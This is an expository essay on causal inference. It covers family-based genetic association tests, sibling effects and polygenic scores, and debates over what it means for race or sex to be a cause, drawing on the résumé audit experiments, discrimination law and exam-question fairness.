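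The calculation compares two groups, as in the analysis of a trial. A child's trait goes into the treatment group if a heterozygous parent passed on A2, and into the control group if the parent passed on A1. A child with two heterozygous parents enters twice, and cancels out if one parent passed on A2 and the other A1. The calculation omits trios without a heterozygous parent.

The test relies on two main assumptions. The first is that which allele a heterozygous parent passes on is independent of everything else that affects the trait, as Mendel's law implies. Departures from a fifty-fifty chance seem to be very small in humans. The second is that adding copies of an allele never reverses the direction of its effect. Lee and Chow's example violates this, since one copy adds 3 and a second takes away 2. If the other parent passed on A1 to 40 percent of the children and A2 to 60 percent, the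 average effect would be 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. The test would detect no effect even though the allele affects everyone, much as the average effect of heart transplants was zero in Zeus's family.

The underlying model also assumes that an allele has the same effects in every family and that environment adds to or subtracts from the trait separately, so it does not address the difficulty that Veller and colleagues raise. If we applied the test to the northern and southern populations, it would still return 1.47, the figure for children of heterozygous parents. Tang and colleagues say that their potential outcomes concern alleles that parents pass on, and that editing a child's genome might need a different definition.

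They also prove that an older method, the transmission disequilibrium test from the early 1990s, tests for the same kind of effect. It uses only children who have a disease, and compares the alleles their parents passed on with those they didn't. If an allele has no effect, heterozygous parents should have passed it to about half of these children. Suppose that in 200 such transmissions, parents passed on the allele 120 times and the other allele 80 times. The test statistic is (120 − 80)²/200 = 8, and chance would produce a value at least that large in about one in 200 studies.

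Tan and colleagues say that the usual family regression estimates causal effects, but Tang and colleagues regard it as a test of association that controls for the parents. *A generalized test of genotype–phenotype causality in population-sampled nuclear families* (Tang and Storey, 2026), which extends the causal test to families with several children, gives an example of what might go wrong with the regression. Parents with two copies of an allele for salt-sensitive blood pressure may develop high blood pressure and cut down on salt, so the whole family eats less of it. In simulations of effects of this general kind, the family regression missed more real causes as the distortion grew, but the generalized test did not.

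Tang and Storey then applied the test to blood pressure in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, using 990 families with one child and 37 with two. Several variants passed the usual threshold, some of them in genes with a plausible role in blood pressure. But 1,064 children is a very small sample for studying common variants. Even an allele with a frequency of 50 percent would need to change systolic pressure by roughly 6 mmHg to reach the threshold, if readings vary by about 18 mmHg between people. Common variants usually change it by less than 1 mmHg, so the estimates for the variants that passed are probably much too large, and some may be flukes. Tang and Storey suggest instead finding candidate variants in a large sample of unrelated people, then testing only those in the families.

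### When siblings affect each other

Studies that compare siblings have to assume that one child's alleles do not influence the other child's trait, as many family designs do (Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues 2026, *Indirect genetic effects of siblings*). The assumption could easily be false for school results, since siblings help, copy and distract one another.

*Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* shows that if each copy of an allele adds α to a child's trait, and each child's trait adds β times its value to the sibling's, then comparing siblings gives α/(1 + β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the comparison gives 0.83. But if one child gained a copy and the sibling's alleles stayed the same, that child's trait would rise by 1/(1 − 0.2²), or about 1.04, because some of the increase comes back through the sibling.

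The two figures correspond to different interventions. In *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison*, Kristensen, Pipper and Hjelmborg (2025) explain that when siblings affect each other, comparing them amounts to an odd intervention that always gives the sibling the opposite of what the child gets. The child's trait then depends on both siblings' alleles, so we would have to write its potential outcome as Y(a, b) instead of Y(a), where a is the child's allele and b is the sibling's. We would also have to say what happens to b.

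### Polygenic scores

Because single variants have such small effects, researchers often combine many of them into a polygenic score. They multiply the number of copies of each allele by its estimated effect and sum the results over many places in the genome. The score can look like a cause, which leads people to ask what raising it by one point would do.

The effect of a one-point rise in a genetic score can depend on which allele changes. Suppose a score for school achievement gives one point for each copy of either of two alleles, and one allele adds 3 test marks per copy and the other adds 1. A one-point rise in the score then adds either 3 marks or 1. Total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way. Veller and colleagues describe ways of averaging over the possible changes that give a sensible effect for a population, but comparisons based on the random inheritance of alleles within families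 do not generally estimate that effect if the alleles' effects differ between families.

The family estimate for a single allele describes the children of heterozygous parents, but the estimate for a score may not describe any particular group, because each family is heterozygous at a different set of places. One family provides information about the allele worth 3 marks, another about the allele worth 1, and the result combines them in proportions that researchers did not choose. Veller and colleagues recommend a narrower use, measuring how much of the variation in a trait comes from the lottery within families. In a population with random mating, the lottery accounts for about half of the variation in a score, and researchers can draw conclusions about the other half only by assuming that the effects are the same in every family.

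Scores can still reveal confounding that would be hard to detect one variant at a time. Corfield and colleagues compared children's scores for educational attainment with their symptoms of depression. Children with higher scores had slightly fewer symptoms, and this association was twice as strong after adjusting for the parents' scores. The difference came from the mothers' scores, not the fathers'. It could be due to something mothers do, or to which women have high scores and which men they have children with. The trio data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

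## Race and sex: replacing the attribute with something that can be changed

Nobody can move the moon, but we know what moving it would mean, and we can use Newton's theory to calculate the result. With a person's race or sex, Rubin argued, we first have to say what would change and what would stay the same.

Pearl illustrates this on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice with two sentences about a woman called Mary. Almost everyone accepts that "Mary would not have gotten pregnant had she been a man", even though nobody could list everything else that would have been different about a male Mary, because none of those differences could make him pregnant. People are less comfortable with "If Mary were a man, her salary would be higher", because her salary would depend on what else was different. If her manager merely took her for a man, she might earn slightly more in the same job. If she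 had grown up as a boy, she might have become an engineer or left school at sixteen. "Being a man" has many versions, as "a medium total cholesterol" did, and they all have the same effect on pregnancy but not on salary.

Pearl still thinks the sentence about salary is well defined. Given a structural causal model with equations for education, self-esteem and pay, we can set Mary's sex to male, let the other variables respond, and calculate her salary. He grants that it is fair to ask how anyone knows the equations, but only while someone is building the model. When a reader asked how to build one if we can't imagine what else would have been different, Pearl answered that the modeler must judge which variables are relevant. He would leave out how Mary's colleagues react to a sex-change operation, for example, unless such an operation is the policy under discussion. That judgment determines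 which male Mary we are talking about, so Pearl does make the choice that Rubin asks for, but at the point where he selects his variables.

Courts face the same choice. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that firing a man for being gay is sex discrimination. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) considers a man fired for being married to a man. If we change his sex and keep his husband, he becomes a woman married to a man, and she would have kept her job. If we change his sex and keep him gay, he becomes a woman married to a woman, and she would have been fired too. The Court's test "directs us to change one thing at a time" (quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues 2025), but to apply it someone must first decide whether the husband or the sexual orientation stays the same.

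### What the employer perceives

One way to avoid these questions is to change what other people believe about Mary instead of changing Mary. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceived race or sex instead of the actual trait. The unit is then the employer at the moment of a decision. An employer who believes an applicant is a man could have believed the same applicant was a woman and still been the same employer, so Holland's reason for excluding attributes does not apply.

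The proposal also gives the treatment a time. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* places it at the moment when the decision maker first perceives the person. If a prosecutor learns a defendant's race on opening the file, the number of victims is already fixed, so a researcher can adjust for it. How hard the prosecutor then looks for further evidence may depend on the defendant's race, so adjusting for that could hide part of the effect.

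If the treatment is a decision-maker's perception of race, anything race did before that perception becomes background. If the police often arrested a defendant because he is Black, his long record counts as a fact of the case, and a prosecutor who responds only to the record shows no effect of race. Weinberger similarly points out that earlier discrimination may have left a job applicant with fewer qualifications, which the current employer's perception of her race cannot explain. He also objects that we would have to know who on a hiring committee perceived what, and when. This seems less serious, since a researcher can define the treatment as what the committee is shown.

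Daniel and colleagues think epidemiologists rarely need to know the effect of race or sex itself. Researchers who study racism can study perceptions of race, and those who want to reduce a health inequality can study changes to whatever sustains it. Others only want to know whether a treatment or habit affects groups differently. British experts who wrote guidelines on drinking reviewed the effects of alcohol on men and women separately and recommended the same limit for both, without asking what would have happened to the men if they had been women.

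### The résumé experiments

An experimenter can change an employer's perception of an applicant's race by changing the name on a résumé. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or one common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back about 9.7 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.5 percent of those with Black names. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white names more than it helped those with Black names.

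Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names from birth certificates and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black Americans, because respondents did not recognize them as Black names. The experiment depended on employers being able to infer race from a name.

The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version in 2022, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance that an employer would get in touch by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25 percent to about 23. Applications with white names were therefore about 9 percent more likely to get a response, compared with 50 percent in the earlier experiment. In percentage points the gaps are closer, 3.2 in the first experiment and 2.1 in this one, because the large companies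 contacted a much larger share of both groups. The jobs also differed, so comparing the two results does not cleanly measure how discrimination has changed.

Companies varied widely around the average. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the team identified 23 companies that discriminated against them. For sex, the average gap was close to zero, but some companies favored men and others favored women. In 2024 the team published a "report card" that graded 97 of the companies.

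Some employers may not notice the race a name suggests. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows that the effect of a name is an effect of perceived race only for decision makers whose perception the name would change. If the name changed the perception of 80 percent of employers and had no effect on the rest, the effect among the 80 percent would be 2.1/0.8, or about 2.6 points. Mendelian randomization uses the same ratio, with a genetic variant in place of the name.

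We can be less sure that the name changes nothing else. An employer may also guess from "Lakisha" where the applicant grew up or how much money her parents had. Leavitt finds from ratings of names that names probably do shift such beliefs. The 2.1 points would then combine a reaction to race with a reaction to whatever else the employer infers from the name. This may not matter much to a court, since the applicant lost the job either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether giving employers more information about applicants would help.

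### Signals and sticks

Weinberger thinks the résumé experiments are easy to justify once we treat the name as a signal of race. If a coin toss sets a barometer's needle, the needle is no guide to the weather. The résumé experimenter also assigns the name at random, but chooses one the applicant would plausibly have had if she were white. Employers react to the name because names are correlated with race outside the experiment.

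He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Authenticity raises the price, but nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure by how much. We could still learn about its effect by listing an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer, provided that buyers can usually trust such descriptions.

This account also covers a study in which nobody's apparent race changed. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police traffic stops in Oakland, California, in daylight and in darkness, when officers can hardly see who is driving. If officers were choosing drivers by race, Black drivers should have made up a larger share of stops in daylight, but the study found little sign of this. Darkness blocks the signal of race, and it would be awkward to say whose perception was the treatment.

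If only accurate signals of race matter, a white applicant whom an employer rejects after mistaking him for Black has not suffered racial discrimination. Weinberger accepts this controversial consequence. Greiner and Rubin's approach would count the rejection as discrimination, which seems better, since the employer treated him badly for the same reason as it would a Black applicant.

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), the political scientists Sen and Wasow treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin color, names, dialect and neighborhood, some of which can change. They recommend two designs. Researchers can expose people to a racial cue, as in the résumé experiments, or compare members of one group who differ in a single element, such as Black families who live in different neighborhoods. Comparisons within a group can measure effects that don't depend on an employer's perceptions,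 such as the effect of a neighborhood on health.

The metaphor doesn't specify which sticks belong in the bundle. Weinberger points out that it also doesn't explain why the experimenters changed names the way they did. Changing Greg to Brad would change a stick too, but it wouldn't test anything about race. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, welcomed the idea but suspected that researchers manipulate the conditions under which people encounter race, not race itself.

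Sometimes the components of race or sex cannot be changed one at a time. A group of academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a woman playing Donald Trump and a man playing Hillary Clinton, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Viewers may still have held Clinton's sex against her, because the same smile looks different on a man. A better version would change the smile too, then the voice and the jokes, until little of Clinton was left to hold fixed. Weinberger concedes that asking about the effect of sex has no clear causal meaning in such cases, but he thinks it does when an employer sees only a résumé.

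### How much of a gap would remain

The approaches so far examine one decision, but a government may want to know how much of a difference between groups would disappear if it changed something. Here are invented figures for an industry where employers are less likely to hire women:

| | Share qualified | Hired if qualified | Hired if not qualified | Hired overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 50% | 20% | 38% |
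| Women | 40% | 40% | 15% | 25% |

Pearl uses a choice of this kind to defend talking about the effect of sex. A policy maker can make hiring blind to sex or remove the inequality in education and training. Pearl calls the effect that passes straight from sex to hiring the direct effect, and the effect that passes through qualifications the indirect effect. If women keep their own qualifications but are hired at men's rates, 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 percent of them are hired, so the direct effect is a gain of 7 points. If women have men's qualifications but are hired at women's rates, 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30 percent are hired, so the indirect effect is a gain of 5 points. The two gains add up to 12 of the 13 points. The last point appears only if both things change, because being qualified raises a man's chance of being hired more than a woman's.

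Pearl recalls proposing to estimate the direct effect of gender on hiring "to the sound of protests" that the effect was undefined. He is right that the 7 points are worth knowing. But the calculation involves changing the hiring rates that employers apply, not changing a woman into a man, and a follower of Rubin could accept a change in rates as an intervention. The policy must also specify which rates blind employers apply to everyone, because a gap of 6 points remains with men's rates and 5 with women's.

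VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, use the same idea to interpret adjusted comparisons between racial groups. If a study adjusts for family circumstances in childhood, they interpret the remaining difference as the inequality that would persist if both groups had the same distribution of those circumstances. In the table, giving women men's qualifications leaves a gap of 38 − 30 = 8 points. This interpretation doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race or sex. VanderWeele and Robinson also describe a more demanding interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin color, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This again requires saying what it would mean to change all of these.

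The simpler interpretation has its own difficulties. Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021), in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, apply it to air pollution, asking how much of a health inequality would remain if Black Americans breathed the same air as comparable white Americans. Ordinary regression gives a biased answer if some other consequence of race, such as income, affects both where people live and their health. Positivity can also fail. In a study of segregation and premature birth, some combinations of race and neighborhood poverty hardly existed, largely because the law had required segregation in parts of the country until the 1960s, so the estimates for those combinations rested on little or no data.

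Equalizing a factor may also change other things. If many more women qualified, employers might raise their requirements or stop doubting women's qualifications, and the 40 percent in the table would no longer hold.

### Race and sex as causes

The philosopher Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour titled their reply to VanderWeele and Robinson "Race and Sex Are Causes". Benmarhnia and colleagues describe a group of writers who deny that the effects of race depend on any hypothetical manipulation. On this view, a researcher who studies only names or incomes is not studying the effects of race.

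The case is strongest for sex. Whether a child is male or female depends mainly on whether the sperm carried an X or a Y chromosome, which is decided nearly at random, much as it is for which copy of BRCA1 a daughter inherits. Boys and girls are therefore born into nearly the same mix of families. If everyone had to apply for a job in the table's industry, the whole gap of 13 points would be an average effect of sex at conception, without any adjustment. This effect is as well defined as that of many genetic variants, and it includes everything that follows from being born a girl, from toys to job interviews.

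Race is not randomly assigned among children of the same parents. Siblings can inherit different variants for skin color, but comparing them gives only the effect of those variants within a family, which is much narrower than the effect of race.

Even a perfect lottery might not answer the question people are asking. Weinberger discusses the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi's imaginary experiment, which changes a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. Suppose a woman who was turned down for a job last week wants to know whether the employer rejected her because of her race. The experiment might not tell her, because if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, she might never have applied. In the table, the 13 points support the claim that sex is a cause, but a court that wanted to know how employers treat women would need a figure like the 7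 points.

In their rejoinder, *How to Reduce Racial Disparities?* (2014), VanderWeele and Robinson say they aimed to interpret such studies causally without imagining interventions that alter race itself. This is compatible with saying that race is a cause, and Daniel and colleagues call the controversy "something of a storm in a teacup". *Causal Agnosticism about Race* takes a more cautious position and recommends withholding judgment, because race often violates the conditions researchers need to infer that something is a cause.

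### What changing only a name leaves out

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the résumé experiments for a different reason. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers* (2018) rejects the idea that researchers can detect discrimination by comparing people who are identical except for race. In her view, race consists of social relationships, including where people tend to live and how others rank them, so two people who are identical in all of those respects do not differ in race in the sense that matters. Her objection is not that race is impossible to change.

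She imagines a society of Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals, who must step off the sidewalk to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied the effect of capes on walking would miss that people make way for Royals and use the cape only to recognize them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2025), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend the objection to perceived race, arguing that perceiving someone's race often cannot be separated from perceiving other things that bear on a decision. Suppose two men are arrested in Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find a Black man there unremarkable but wonder what brought a white man to the neighborhood. So even if a researcher gives both men's files the same address, the prosecutor may interpret it differently in each.

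Weinberger replies that putting a cape on a Non-Royal would not explain why the society has Royals, but would be a very good test of whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently. He adds that the law needs such tests because an employer may legally reject an applicant out of plain dislike, and a court has to be able to tell that from a reaction to race. This answers the claim that the experiments cannot detect discrimination, but not her claim that the name captures only a small part of what race does.

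Mossé and colleagues try to keep both race and the things that make it up by describing them at two levels. They use the example of a bird that pecks at anything red. We can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red, without conflict, since red is a coarser description of the same color. They likewise treat race as a coarse description of appearance, ancestry and social position. No one can change it without changing some of these, just as no one can turn a red object blue without changing its shade. This removes the apparent paradox. But the coarse claim is exact only if every way of making the change has the same effect. The bird treats crimson and scarlet alike, but employers may not treat every way of being Black alike, which is the problem of versions again.

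Leavitt suggests that an effect of race can be causal even if we don't hold everything else equal. Suppose a prosecutor charges 50 percent of the people arrested in Brownsville and 30 percent of those arrested on the rich, mostly white Upper East Side, whatever their race, and that 80 percent of Black arrestees and 20 percent of white arrestees are arrested in Brownsville, the rest on the Upper East Side. If we compare files from the same neighborhood, the effect of race is zero. If we let neighborhood differ by race as it actually does, the prosecutor charges 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 percent of Black arrestees and 34 percent of white ones, an effect of 12 points. Leavitt calls the first the all-else-equal effect and the second the within-race effect, and treats both as causal because each compares how the same prosecutor would respond to two different sets of files.

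The choice of effect can change the conclusion. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on campaigning in Spanish and found that Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates when he estimated the within-race effect, but found no preference when he estimated the all-else-equal effect. Both numbers are well defined. As Kohler-Hausmann says, whether 12 points is the effect of race or of neighborhood depends on what we take race to include. It also matters whether a prosecutor is entitled to consider the address, because that determines whether the effect is discrimination. Leavitt also allows mixed effects, which hold fixed the features the law permits a decision maker to use, such as whether the person was carrying a weapon, and let the others vary.

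### Unfair exam questions

Exam designers have to sort features this way when a question seems to favor one group. About 27 percent more boys than girls correctly answered a mathematics question about basketball on the 1987 SAT, the American college entrance test. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* replaces sex with something people could change, a student's exposure to male-dominated sports. It asks how a girl would have answered with a boy's usual exposure, rather than how she would have answered as a boy. Researchers could test this by teaching some students the rules of basketball beforehand.

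Another question, from a 2019 New York algebra exam, requires students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. The paper separates two ways that still learning English can affect a student's answer. The student may not know words like "tricycle", which is unfair because that vocabulary has nothing to do with algebra. Understanding lessons taught in English also affects how much algebra the student has learned, which is what the exam is supposed to measure. The unfair part is the effect of vocabulary among students with the same ability in algebra.

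Consistency now applies to the component. A boy's actual answer has to be the answer he would give with a boy's usual exposure to sports. To estimate the effect from exam results alone, the paper also assumes that every boy has high exposure and every girl low exposure. For students of ability θ, and with no other differences between the groups to adjust for, the effect is

P(correct | boy, θ) − P(correct | girl, θ).

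Exposure does not appear in this formula. Exam designers have long used the same comparison to flag suspicious questions. The data would look the same if the cause were boredom with sports or some other component perfectly correlated with sex. The researchers identify exposure as the cause from their knowledge of the subject, not from the exam results. The advantage is that the claim is now about something a trial could change.

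The paper applies the method to 2,200 American adults who took a short mathematics test. Two questions expressed numbers as words, one with a taxi fare per "quarter mile" and the other with the price of books per "dozen". After adjusting for income and college education, the researchers concluded that weak English vocabulary made both questions harder, even among people of equal mathematical ability. Older methods that only compare groups had flagged the same two questions. The researchers used vocabulary scores to define the groups, which guaranteed the assumption that vocabulary goes perfectly with group membership. But a low score may also reflect how much someone reads, or how carefully they took the test. To check, the researchers could give a random half of the adults the same questions with "12 books" instead of "a dozen".
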